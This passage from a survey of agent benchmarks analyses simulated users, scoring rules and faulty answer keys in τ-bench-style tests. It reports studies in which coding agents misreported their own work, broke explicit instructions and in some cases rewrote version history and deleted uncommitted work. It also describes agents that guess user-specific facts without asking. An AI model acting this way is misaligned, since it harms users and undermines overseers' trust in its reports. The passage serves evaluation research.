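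UserLM-8b's opening messages were as varied as people's, and it predicted the wording of real users in a separate collection much better than assistants prompted to play users did. When solving coding and maths problems through conversation, GPT-4o succeeded 74.6% of the time with another GPT-4o as the user and 57.4% with UserLM-8b. Naous and colleagues conclude that realistic simulated users reveal weaknesses that don't show up with cooperative ones. But the score would also fall if UserLM-8b left out or garbled part of the problem.

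Zhou and colleagues found signs of this on τ-bench. They tested UserLM-8b and three other models that developers had trained to simulate users or write like people. The agent succeeded less often with all four models than with people, and the models' indexes ranged from 46.9 to 67.2. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower success to the models' trouble following a complex role. UserLM-8b sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent. It also gave nearly twice as many order numbers and similar identifiers per turn as people did.

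Both sets of results can be right. Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8b on broad aims so that it would choose its own words, while a τ-bench brief is full of details and fallback preferences. To test whether the model stayed in its role, they had the assistant ask the simulated user to answer its own quiz question. A model can pass that test by declining to answer and still lose track of a long brief. That would be a serious fault in a test of recovery, because the agent can't find out what the user wants if the simulated user has lost track of it.

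Describing human behaviour in the prompt didn't solve the problem either. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. The model was then polite in 28% of turns, down from 44% and closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But it hedged in 13% of turns, up from 7%, while people hedged in only 6%. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

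Most of that fall came from the score for error reactions, which dropped from 73.6 to 50.1. This score is sensitive to small changes because the behaviours are rare. Emotional wording fell from 1.3% of turns, the same as for people, to 0.7%, which lowered that feature's score from 100 to 70. But the calibration error also rose from 0.18 to 0.29, so the new prompt made the agent's success rate less realistic too.

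More specific descriptions have worked better in other settings. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked on a maths problem or wrote a document with one of nine assistants. They drew up a profile of each person from the conversation, with details such as message length, grammar, how the person gave feedback and which concepts they understood. GPT-4o then played that person. With the profile added, the correlation between the assistants' ratings in simulation and people's ratings of them rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing.

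These profiles describe individuals, while Zhou and colleagues' prompt gave every customer the same tendencies. However, Dou and colleagues took each profile from the same conversation that the simulator was meant to match. This gave their method an advantage, and it is less clear how well it would work for a new user. Individual differences were large. In about a third of 34 pairs of people who worked on the same problem with the same assistant, one person got the right answer and the other didn't.

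### What people do after an agent's mistake

Neither of the τ-bench studies directly measured how people respond to a misunderstanding. Participants were role-playing, so a wrong return had no real consequences for them, and they had less reason to check the agent's work or get angry about mistakes. Zhou and colleagues' score for error reactions counts words over the whole conversation, whether or not the agent has made an error. The word "instead" counts as a change of approach, so a customer who asks for "the red one instead" in an ordinary exchange may add to the total. Both studies cover short customer-service conversations, not coding or other long tasks where a mistake can go unnoticed for many steps.

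Logs of real coding sessions fill some of that gap. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected nearly 18,000 sessions from developers who had chosen to publish them. In sessions with Claude Code, developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and after 45.7% of turns they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

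Unlike a knowledge-bounded user, these developers mostly supplied the missing information without being asked. A change of mind was seldom the reason. In fewer than one session in ten, a language model classified the developer as someone who redirected the goal partway through.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied what developers objected to. They took 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from an earlier release of SWE-chat, and used GPT-5.4 to extract 16,118 episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27%, and misreported its own work in 23%, with some overlap. In one misreading, a developer who wanted separate pages asked for pagination, and the agent built a page that scrolled endlessly.

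Underspecified instructions contributed to 44% of the misreadings but only 15% of all episodes, so tests that remove information from a task cover a fairly small part of what real developers correct. These shares are approximate because GPT-5.4's labels for causes matched the experts' labels in only 72% of a sample.

Only 9% of the episodes had a visible resolution, and in 91% of those the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. Agents corrected themselves in 3%. These figures understate how often agents recover. Episodes without a visible resolution aren't necessarily failures, since developers often move on without confirming that something works. Tang and colleagues also count an episode only if the developer pushed back, which excludes mistakes that developers quietly fixed themselves and most of those that an agent repaired before anybody complained.

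In about 90% of episodes the developer lost only time or trust, and in 8% the agent caused damage that was easy to reverse. In eleven episodes the damage was hard to undo, such as when an agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted uncommitted work.

### Comparing simulated replies with recorded ones

Recorded sessions also make it possible to check a simulated user against the person it represents. *SWE-Together* (2026) turns sessions into tasks with a simulated developer, and counts how much correction each agent needs. It checks the simulator separately:

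intent coverage = 0.70 × recall + 0.30 × precision

Recall measures how much of what the original developer wanted appears in the simulator's messages, and precision measures how much of the content of those messages matches what the developer wanted. These metrics can show whether the simulator asked for the right things, but for a faithful test of recovery, the simulator must also object at the right moments.

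*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) compared four user simulators on 89 recorded sessions. The paper's own simulator keeps a list of what the developer wanted, what would satisfy each request and what had prompted it. If the developer complained about an early commit, for example, the simulator complains only if the new agent also commits too early. The simulator from SWE-Together follows a script of the developer's messages and when to send them. The one from the SWE-Interact benchmark plays a terse colleague, and the fourth gets only a list of goals.

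A language model then looked for four kinds of error in 178 replays with each simulator. The table gives the share of replays with at least one:

| Simulator | Asked too early | Asked for extra work | Let the agent continue when the developer had stepped in | Left out a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals only | 77.5% | 64.0% | 1.7% | 18.5% |
| SWE-Interact | 53.4% | 70.2% | 3.4% | 23.6% |
| SWE-Together | 12.9% | 44.9% | 96.1% | 35.4% |
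| SWE-WhatIf | 33.1% | 52.2% | 5.6% | 21.3% |

The simulator given only a list of goals often revealed its requirements earlier than the developer had, which removes the need for a later correction. SWE-Together's simulator rarely did this. But when a new agent departed from the recording, the simulator often had no suitable message in its script and told the agent to carry on.

Kim and colleagues also ran two versions of the same agent with each simulator. They told one version to repeat the actions that the real developer had objected to and the other, the careful agent, to avoid them. They scored each version by the share of the developer's goals it achieved, lowering the score if the simulated user sent more messages than the developer had and raising it if the simulated user sent fewer. The careful agent should score higher with a realistic simulated user. With SWE-WhatIf's simulator,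 it scored higher on 52 tasks and lower on 23. The other three simulators showed no significant difference between the versions, so a benchmark built on them might give an agent little credit for avoiding a misunderstanding.

In a separate study, 16 people who use coding agents read replays of their own sessions and judged the replies written by simulated versions of themselves. They marked 49% of the replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as unlike them. Three participants noticed that the simulator kept insisting on points they would have let go. The simulator also reads every tool call and result, which a developer may only skim, so it can object to a mistake that a real user would have missed.

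## Whether the simulated user follows its own instructions

Role adherence is how well a simulated user follows the instructions the benchmark gave it. A simulated customer can sound unlike any real person and still give the agent a fair test, as long as it follows those instructions.

A simulated user can follow its instructions without behaving like a real person, and the reverse is also possible. BFCL's scripted user follows its instructions perfectly but ignores the agent's replies, which a real person wouldn't do. UserLM-8b, which Naous and colleagues trained on real users' messages, has the opposite problem. A detector of AI-written text rated its opening messages 80% likely to be human on average, compared with 90% for real people's messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. But when it played users with coding and maths problems, it often made demands that weren't in its instructions, such as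 that a function be named "rabbit". Its rate of added demands was 43.8%, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o.

A model can also follow one part of its instructions and break another. GPT-4o rarely added demands. But when the assistant asked it to answer its own quiz question, it stayed in the user's role only 39% of the time, compared with 94% for UserLM-8b. When the assistant suggested a different topic, GPT-4o kept to its original request 71% of the time, compared with 95% for UserLM-8b. This matters for recovery because a simulated user that accepts whatever the agent proposes will also accept the agent's misunderstandings.

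### Scoring the user separately from the agent

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested role adherence on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family: 114 in phone support, 50 in airline service, 114 in retail and 97 in banking. GPT-5.5 was always the agent. Seven other models each played the customer, with one run per task.

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight pass-or-fail criteria for each task. It used the customer's private brief, the general rules for simulated users, the list of tools the customer could use, and one sample conversation showing what situations might arise. Each criterion had to quote the instruction it came from and apply only to the customer. GPT-5.6-Sol reviewed the criteria, then Opus 4.8 graded the conversations without being told which model had played the customer.

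User Fidelity Score = conversations in which every applicable criterion passed ÷ all scored conversations

This is a strict standard. Tasks have 5.7 criteria on average, so a customer with an independent 95% chance of passing each one would score only about 75%.

The table gives the results from September 2026. The success and overall fidelity columns average the four domains equally.

| Simulated customer | Agent's success | Fidelity | Fidelity in phone support | Cost per conversation |
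|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6% | 86.4% | 71.1% | 5.6¢ |
| Gemma 31B | 73.7% | 84.5% | 78.1% | 1.8¢ |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 77.8% | 47.4% | 18.4¢ |
| Gemma 26B | 72.0% | 75.9% | 58.8% | 1.5¢ |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.0% | 75.2% | 73.7% | 0.6¢ |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9% | 61.2% | 25.4% | 2.5¢ |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.4% | 59.9% | 32.5% | 1.4¢ |

The same agent's success rate varied by 15.2 points depending on which model played the customer. Excluding GPT-5.4-mini halves that range to 7.6 points.

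The agent's success rate is a poor guide to how faithfully the simulated customer follows its instructions. With Qwen3.6-35B as the customer, the agent had its third-highest success rate, although Qwen's fidelity was the second lowest. In phone support, the agent succeeded 94.7% of the time with either Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini as the customer, but Sonnet followed all its instructions in 47% of conversations and GPT-4.1-mini in 74%.

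Across all seven, the simulated customer broke at least one instruction in 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded. The published figures imply a rate of over 40% in phone support and about 13% in the other three domains combined. Barres and colleagues had found the phone-support customer more reliable than the retail one, so the result may depend on what counts as an error or on which model plays the customer.

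Jain and Sandhu sort the failures into four kinds. The examples of premature disclosure and ungrounded statements come from their recorded conversations, and the others are made up.

| Failure | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Premature disclosure | Giving information before the agent asks | The customer opens with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." |
| Ungrounded statement | Inventing facts or claiming to have done something | The customer claims to be turning off airplane mode but never uses the tool, and the phone stays in airplane mode |
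| Goal deviation | Stopping early, abandoning the goal or accepting a result the brief rules out | A customer who should insist on an exchange accepts a refund |
| Missed information | Withholding an answer or skipping a requested action | The agent asks for an order number that is in the brief, and the customer doesn't give it |

### Information given too early

Every simulated customer had an instruction to "Wait for the agent to ask for specific information before providing it." Breaking this rule was the most common failure, with 480 cases, compared with 134 cases of goal deviation.

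Jain and Sandhu measured each failure's effect on the agent by comparing conversations with and without that failure for the same simulator and domain. Goal deviation lowered the agent's success rate by 51.5 points on average. Premature disclosure lowered it by 4.3 points on average, though the median effect was a rise of 3.3 points. A benchmark's ordinary score can therefore show that a simulated customer abandoned its goal, but it usually won't show that the customer disclosed information too early.

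In successful conversations, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions on average when the customer disclosed information early. This pattern held for all seven simulators. Jain and Sandhu describe it as a causal effect, but they didn't control when customers disclosed information, so differences between the tasks may explain part of it. More faithful simulators also had longer conversations. The correlation between fidelity and the agent's average number of turns was 0.955, although this is based on only seven simulators.

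The small effect on success makes sense for details such as a name and phone number. A customer-service agent has to identify the caller anyway, so a customer who volunteers them saves it a question without changing the outcome. This does little harm to a test of tool use, since the agent must still find the right account and make the right changes.

A simulated user that doesn't follow its instructions can ruin a test of recovery. If the customer with two shirts mentions the colour in the first message, an agent that would otherwise have guessed which shirt the customer meant gets full marks, and the test misses the problem.

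*BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much early disclosure can matter when agents don't reliably get the facts by asking. Its 50 tasks come from the workflows of a payments company, and customers have private constraints that the agent must discover. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded 43.3% of the time under normal conditions and 70.0% when the opening request included everything the customer knew. That version had no simulated user, so some of the gain may come from avoiding a long conversation. It also disclosed far more than a simulated user's typical slip would.

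A simulated customer who opens with a name and phone number is realistic, since many real callers do the same. The rule against this is still worth enforcing because the test depends on the agent asking for those details.

### How far to trust the fidelity score

The same model, Opus 4.8, wrote and graded the criteria, so any misreading of a brief could affect both steps. One author checked the results by reading ten tasks in full and another 50 criteria and judgments, and this small audit led to two changes in the method. Each task was run only once, so some of the differences between simulators are due to chance. A different agent might also have provoked different failures.

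In phone support, a program can check whether the simulated customer took the required actions, without relying on a judge. Of the 658 conversations that could be checked, 54 were missing at least one required action. In 23 of those, the customer still passed every criterion that applied, so the score doesn't always reflect even concrete failures.

A single score also doesn't show how a simulator tends to fail. Without the criteria on early disclosure, Qwen3.6-35B rises from sixth to third and Gemma 26B falls from fourth to last. Looking at disclosure separately would make sense for a recovery test, because a simulator with a good overall score may still give away the missing fact.

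Other measures of simulated users also miss faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, gave simulated users ten faults, such as stopping early, revealing requirements at the start and approving broken work. Three existing sets of measures each detected only five or six. Their combined scores even favoured users who approved broken work, a serious fault in a recovery test because these users never tell the agent that anything is wrong. The paper's own measures detected all ten, but were less useful for screening. Its measures of group behaviour identified a group in which every user approved broken work, but did no better than chance when only half did.

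### Changing the model that plays the user

If the simulated user's behaviour affects the score, replacing the model that plays the user should also change the score. The table compares studies that changed this model while keeping the agent and tasks the same. *TurnFlow* (2026) uses fixed rules to determine what the user does next, and uses the language model only to interpret the agent's messages and phrase the user's replies.

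| Study | Agent | Simulated user | Models compared | Agent's success | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and Sandhu | GPT-5.5 | Free to improvise from a brief | 7 | 64.4–79.6% | 15.2 points |
| Seshadri and colleagues | GPT-4o | Free to improvise from a brief | 4 | 67.0–75.9% | 8.9 points |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Fixed list of answers | 3 | 39.2–44.5% | 5.3 points |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | Brief with strict rules on when to act | 4 | 30.7–36.0% | 5.3 points |
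| *TurnFlow* | Four agents | Next move chosen by rules | 3 | 29–44% | 1–4 points per agent |

The pattern suggests that limiting what the simulated user can say or do makes scores less dependent on which model plays the user. If the answer is already written down, switching models can change the wording but is less likely to change the facts.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The studies used different agents and tasks, and a range tends to grow with the number of models compared. If Jain and Sandhu had tested only three of their seven simulators, chosen at random, the expected range would have been about 9 points instead of 15. Chen and colleagues' three simulators (GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5) all came from OpenAI and may have behaved more alike than models from different companies. The range also depends on the task. On Jain and Sandhu's banking tasks, the agent's success varied by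 only 4.6 points across all seven simulators, even though those simulated users were free to improvise.

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) tests this more directly by pairing a GPT-5.4 agent with a free simulated user and with one restricted to a set of preferences. GPT-5 and the smaller Phi-4 each played both users. The agent's accuracy depended heavily on which model played the free user but stayed stable when the user was restricted. The restricted user also revealed less information too early, which made conversations longer. These results support the explanation, but they cover only two user models.

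Agents' rankings seem to depend less on the choice of simulator than their scores do. In *TurnFlow*, the four agents ranked in the same order with all three simulators. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for emotional-support chatbots in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*. Their usual simulated user opens up only when the chatbot responds well, for example by accurately reflecting a feeling. When they replaced it with a prompted general-purpose model, the ranking of 12 systems barely changed, but all the scores rose.

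Scores from tests that used different simulators may not be comparable. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) ran the same Sonnet 4.5 agent, including some deliberately impaired versions, on the same retail tasks with two simulated customers. The agent succeeded 32% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer and 21% with GPT-5.4. If two developers had each used one of these customers, they could easily have mistaken this gap for a difference between their agents.

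### Making simulated users more faithful

Some failures are easy to fix. Zhao and colleagues found that their simulated customer broke the turn-taking rules in 4 of 50 tasks, for example by approving several requests at once. After they spelled out the order of actions in the prompt, the customer followed the rules in every task. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, adds a step that revises the user's messages. Human annotators found no fault with the user in 97.5% of conversations with this step and 82.5% without it. Without the step, the user was especially likely to claim abilities it didn't have, such as running code.

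*ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) returns to the idea behind the agenda-based simulators of 2007. Its simulated customer keeps its remaining goals in a stack. For each reply, a language model first updates the stack with fixed commands, such as adding a goal or removing a finished one, then writes the message. The customer had broken an instruction in 33.6% of the agent's successes with ARGUS, compared with 48.1% to 60.6% with five other designs. These rates are all higher than Jain and Sandhu's 24.4%, but the two studies used different criteria and models.

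A simulated customer that follows its instructions more faithfully can make the test easier or harder. When Qwen3-235B played the customer, replacing the standard τ²-bench design with ARGUS raised the agent's success on retail tasks from 50.4% to 64.4%, but lowered it on airline tasks from 47.2% to 42.4%. An unfaithful customer can make a weak agent look good by revealing too much, or make a good agent fail by forgetting part of the request.

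## Grading recoveries that are partial, late or lucky

Even when the simulated user follows its instructions, a benchmark still has to decide what each attempt is worth. Suppose the customer who wrote "return the shirt I bought last week" wants to return the blue shirt, not the white one, and wants the refund on a credit card. The account contains neither fact. The shop allows the agent eight actions, counting each tool call and each message to the customer as one. It doesn't require confirmation before a return, but it charges $5 to cancel one. Five agents try the task:

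- The asker opens the account and the order, asks which shirt and which payment method, and files the right return.
- The guesser picks the blue shirt and the credit card without asking, and happens to be right.
- The repairer returns the white shirt and tells the customer, who replies that they meant the blue one and want the refund on their credit card. It cancels the first return and files the right one, but the $5 fee stays on the account.
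- The forgetful agent asks both questions, gets both answers, then returns the white shirt with the refund to the credit card.
- The slow agent makes the repairer's mistake and gets the same correction. It rereads the order, the returns policy and the status of the first return, then cancels that return with its last action. It never returns the blue shirt.

The task has four checkpoints: the agent opened the right order, the blue shirt has a return on file, the refund goes to the credit card, and the white shirt has no return on file. The final-state score compares the whole database with the expected one, as τ-bench does. Grounded credit counts a checkpoint only if the agent had obtained the facts that checkpoint depends on, whether by asking or by being corrected.

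| Agent | Final state | Checkpoints | Question recall | Grounded checkpoints | Success within 3 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asker | 1 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | No |
| Guesser | 1 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 4 | Yes |
| Repairer | 0 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 4 of 4 | No |
| Forgetful agent | 0 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 | No |
| Slow agent | 0 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 4 | No |

Only the guesser succeeds within three actions, and it has the lowest grounded score. With a budget of four actions, the asker also succeeds. InterruptBench starts counting when the user's message arrives, so it would measure only the repairer and the slow agent.

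The repairer passes every checkpoint but gets no marks for the final state because of a $5 fee. Its final-state score is the same as the forgetful agent's, though most customers would prefer the repairer. The checkpoint score is too lenient because no checkpoint covers fees. Adding one would lower the repairer's score to 4 of 5, but the designers would have had to think of it in advance.

An agent that opened the order and stopped would also pass two of the four checkpoints, because the white shirt would have no return on file. Weights can reduce the credit for doing nothing:

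weighted score = 100 × (weights of the checkpoints passed ÷ sum of all weights)

If returning the blue shirt has a weight of 5, returning the white shirt 4, the refund 2 and opening the order 1, the slow agent scores 42% and the forgetful agent 25%. Swapping the weights for the white shirt and the refund reverses those scores. Readers can't see the effect of the weights from the total alone, so a benchmark should also report which checkpoints each agent passed.

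### How repeated attempts reward a guess

LHAW and HiL-Bench report pass@3, which lucky guesses can raise. An agent that knows the payment method and chooses the shirt at random has a pass@3 of 87.5% (1 − 0.5³) and a pass^3 of 12.5% (0.5³).

An agent that asks, and then completes the return 90% of the time, has a pass@3 of 99.9% and a pass^3 of 73%. It scores 12 points higher than the guessing agent on pass@3 and 60 points higher on pass^3. If a second fact is missing, such as which of two payment methods to use, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, which gives a pass@3 of 58% and a pass^3 of less than 2%.

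Making the answer hard to guess reduces lucky passes, but pass@3 still gives an agent three chances to guess. Even at HiL-Bench's limit of 5% success without asking, an agent would have a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

These figures assume each guess is independent. An agent might instead always choose the first shirt in the list. If that shirt is right on half the tasks, the agent succeeds every time on those and never on the others, so its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 50%. This agent looks four times as reliable on pass^3 as the agent that chooses at random, although neither knows which shirt the customer wants. To detect a lucky habit, a benchmark has to track what the agent learned.

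### Grounded credit in EA-Bench

*EA-Bench* (Wan, Xu and Zhao, November 2026) made that record part of the score. It adapts 63 base tasks from AppWorld-UL and two office-work benchmarks, WorkBench and JobBench. The 33 Easy tasks are mostly structured jobs in apps, such as buying camping supplies or rescheduling meetings. The 30 Hard tasks involve databases and long documents. In one, the agent combines 3,930 IT service records with an asset inventory and project budgets to produce a four-sheet workbook and a list of gaps.

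Wan and colleagues first drew each task as a graph of steps, with arrows showing which steps depend on others. In the camping task, the agent reads a list of required items, checks what friends have promised to bring, subtracts those items and orders the rest. Doubt about one friend's promise therefore affects everything the agent buys. They used the graphs to create three kinds of problem:

- Missing information, where the agent doesn't get a fact the task requires.
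- Redundant information, where extra material looks relevant but doesn't change the answer.
- Conflicting information, where two statements disagree and nothing available to the agent settles which is right.

Some versions combine these problems. AI-assisted checks and human experts narrowed 792 candidates to 232 conditions, which comprise a complete version of each base task and 169 imperfect versions. The checks covered whether the agent could still infer a missing fact, and the experts removed versions that didn't resemble real users' mistakes.

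In one version of the camping task, it's unclear whether the supplies promised by a friend, Sam, should count. GPT-5.5 decided they shouldn't and ordered four pads without asking, which was wrong. The model had completed the task when the instructions were clear.

Wan and colleagues compare what each agent asked for with what it needed:

information gap = facts requested − facts needed

tool-call gap = calls made − (required operations + 1 if the user must supply anything)

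The extra call allows for one message that asks for everything at once. "Facts needed" means the smallest set of facts that determines the correct result, which can exclude some of the missing facts. For example, if the shirt customer says they've decided to keep both shirts, the agent no longer needs a payment method.

In the original shirt task, the asker has an information gap of 0 and the guesser has a gap of −2. The guesser never obtained two necessary facts, although its negative gap makes it look efficient. In EA-Bench, failed attempts on the Easy tasks had a negative average gap for all nine models. Needless questions make the gap positive, as when GPT-6 Astra asked whether a credit had been applied although the task file showed that it was in effect. An average near zero can hide too many questions in some attempts and too few in others, so Wan and colleagues plot the positive and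 negative gaps separately.

Imperfect instructions increased tool calls on the Easy tasks by 14% to 72%, depending on the model. Agents asked for almost no facts when the instructions were complete and about 1.4 per attempt when they weren't.

### Does ungrounded mean guessed?

Of the successful Easy attempts with imperfect instructions, 22.7% were ungrounded. The table breaks this down by model, with counts calculated from the published percentages. Each model attempted 114 imperfect conditions.

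| Agent | Successes | Grounded successes | Ungrounded share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92 | 91 | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 81 | 60 | 26% |
| HY4 | 81 | 68 | 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73 | 53 | 27% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 68 | 48 | 29% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 67 | 45 | 33% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65 | 43 | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58 | 46 | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 37 | 26% |

The rate of ungrounded success differs greatly between models. GPT-6 Astra had one ungrounded success in 92, while the other eight models together had 143 in 543, or 26%. Kimi K3 and HY4 tie on successes, but requiring evidence puts HY4 eight ahead and moves GLM-5.3 up from eighth to sixth.

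In their abstract, Wan and colleagues attribute ungrounded successes to agents that guessed user-specific values without confirming them. In the results, they describe agents that submitted correct answers without fully reviewing the files a task depended on, and call this guessing too. But an agent that skips a file may have found the same fact elsewhere. If two files conflict, an agent that reads only the correct one may never notice the conflict, in which case it hasn't knowingly guessed.

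Unread files don't seem to be the main explanation for ungrounded successes. Agents could also have skipped files when the instructions were complete, yet every success there was grounded. Ungrounded successes appeared only after Wan and colleagues altered the information. Agents may have been guessing, or the score may check only the altered facts. "Ungrounded" is therefore best understood as a correct result without enough evidence.

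A customer who gets the right refund may not care how the agent chose the card. Grounded credit matters more to a developer who wants to know whether the agent will choose correctly for the next customer, but it would be unfair to an agent that made a sound inference the designers had missed.

The Hard tasks are much less informative about recovery. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.9% on the weighted checks and no other model scored above 15%, so most had little room to do worse with imperfect instructions. Only GPT-6 Astra asked the user anything. Five models also have identical scores and average numbers of tool calls on tasks with one missing fact. Wan and colleagues mention "shared executions" in a note on their statistics, so some of these results may come from the same runs.

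### When the customer and the checker disagree

Grounded credit depends on the benchmark having identified the correct result. Zhou and colleagues found reason to doubt this when they asked the people who had played τ-bench's customers whether the agent had completed their task. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those with a reward of 1. Participants therefore reported success at least as often when the checker recorded a failure as when it recorded a success.

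The customer, like the checker, may be wrong about whether the agent succeeded. A customer may read the agent's message that a refund is on its way and not know that it went to the wrong gift card. Zhou and colleagues' interface showed some of the agent's tool activity, but participants would have had to read it carefully to spot such an error. Participants may also have approved of an agent that broke the shop's policy to give them what they wanted.

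Some of the apparent disagreement may also come from correct refusals. The survey included an option for tasks that failed because of a policy the agent had clearly explained, and 81% of the conversations where it was chosen had a reward of 1. If the 33% includes these cases, the customer's answer and the checker's result may both be right, since the customer didn't get what they asked for and the agent was supposed to refuse.

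Audits show that the checker is sometimes wrong. In *SABER*, a study for Amazon, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-bench. One answer key required the agent to exchange an item for the same item, which the shop's policy forbids. Another required a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the airline's policy requires the customer to have changed or cancelled the booking and this customer had done neither. They estimate that such errors limited scores to about 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks.

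They also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail ones lacked detail. In one of these, the customer wants to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the benchmark accepts only one. The task accidentally tests how agents handle ambiguity, but asking may not help because the simulated customer can pick the wrong card.

Cuadron and colleagues corrected the answers and added detail to the instructions. The table gives average success over three runs in December 2025 for three models that newer ones have since replaced.

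| Agent | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 went from last to first on the airline tasks. Some of the improvement may come from clearer instructions that made the tasks easier, so the change in rank doesn't measure the effect of the wrong answers alone.

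The *Benchmark* page of Princeton HAL's public leaderboard for agents lists known faults in 24 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks. HAL's cleaned version removes those tasks instead of repairing them. This avoids arguments about the right correction but leaves only 26 tasks, so one success changes a score by almost 4 points. Sierra, where Yao and colleagues created τ-bench, later included corrections from Amazon and Anthropic in τ³-Bench.

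A rough calculation suggests that wrong answer keys can't explain all the disagreement in Zhou and colleagues' study. If the limits of 70% and 92% are right, about 24 of the 165 tasks can't be passed by acting correctly, or about 73 conversations at three per task. Participants judged about 127 zero-reward conversations successful, so at least 54 need another explanation, such as an ambiguous brief or a customer who missed an error. Rescoring the conversations with corrected answers, wherever the customer's brief hadn't changed, would give a better estimate.

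Running a task's reference solution may not reveal a wrong answer, because the solution and the answer key can contain the same mistake. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces this problem in its audit of policy-based tests. People should therefore read the tasks as well. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) replayed its reference solutions, yet a manual review of all 580 tasks found 101 that needed correction before release.

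### Several right answers and lasting side effects

A customer may be equally happy with more than one result. In one airline task, Cuadron and colleagues changed the answer key to accept a booking with either no checked bags or three free ones. In another, for three passengers, they accepted 0, 3, 6 or 9 bags. This stops the checker from failing an agent over a detail the customer never specified. But a customer who said nothing about luggage probably wouldn't be as happy with nine bags as with none, so a long list of accepted results can excuse a bad guess.

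If a test checks only the requested change, an agent can pass by returning the blue shirt even if it also cancels an unrelated order. *Agent-Diff* (2026) compares the full state of the environment before and after each of its 224 tasks, so it can detect changes to records the agent should have left alone. The same approach would detect the repairer's $5 fee. It works best when the designers also specify which differences don't matter, such as a note the agent added to the customer's file.

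A check of the final state can also miss harm that the agent has already reversed. If the shop refunded the $5, the repairer's database might match the expected one, even though the customer had to spot the mistake. A separate count of changes made and undone would record this. Cuadron and colleagues measure how far the number of changes in each attempt differs from the number in the reference solution. For Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, each difference cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for a difference in actions that only read information.

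Part of that contrast comes from the scoring rule, because only changes to the database, not reads, can make it differ from the expected result. The count also includes repairs as deviations. The reference solution for the shirt task makes one change, returning the blue shirt, while the repairer makes three. An agent that left the white shirt's return in place would also make only one change and appear to match the reference.

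If an action can't be undone, the score can only measure whether the agent avoided the mistake. In one task from *DetourBench* (2026), the agent gathers evidence before a freight-dispatch deadline and then commits to one of three plans. One plan leads to success, and the other two put the agent in a state it can't leave. The shortest successful route has 20 actions. Designers can use this exact minimum to set a sensible action budget, whereas the three-action budget in the shirt example left no room for a question.

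A failed attempt can also be more careful than a successful one. *OpenClawBench* (2026) therefore separates an attempt's outcome from the risk in the agent's behaviour. It flags attempts that passed despite high-risk behaviour and those that failed despite low-risk behaviour. An agent that charged the right card by guessing instead of asking could belong in the first group.

An attempt can also go unfinished through no fault of the agent. An audit in Sierra's *benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios* found that simulated users sometimes end the conversation too early. If that happened just before the slow agent returned the blue shirt, the final state would look the same as if the agent had run out of actions.

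### Grading by what the user needs

The shirt customer knows what they want but has left it out. Users can also ask for the wrong thing because they don't understand the problem. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a user who asks for a module to retry payments that time out. The logs show that most of these payments actually went through, so an agent that follows the request exactly would cause customers to be charged twice. Asking the user wouldn't help if they don't know that the payments went through either.

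Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. They set five requirements for each task before testing any agent. The first instruction covers at most two, but the agent can discover the rest from the code, the records or experiments. Reviewers checked that the evidence for every requirement was available and pointed to only one correct behaviour. This makes the standard fairer than AM-Bench's, under which an agent can fail for breaking a restriction it had no way to discover.

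The agent can submit its work up to four times. If a submission fails, the simulated user describes a visible consequence, such as an order charged twice, and writes a new instruction. Liu and colleagues use two measures:

Score@k = share of requirements met at the k-th submission

Success@k = share of tasks with every requirement met at the k-th submission

The table gives results from October 2026, with Score first and Success second. In the last column, agents had the full specification and one submission.

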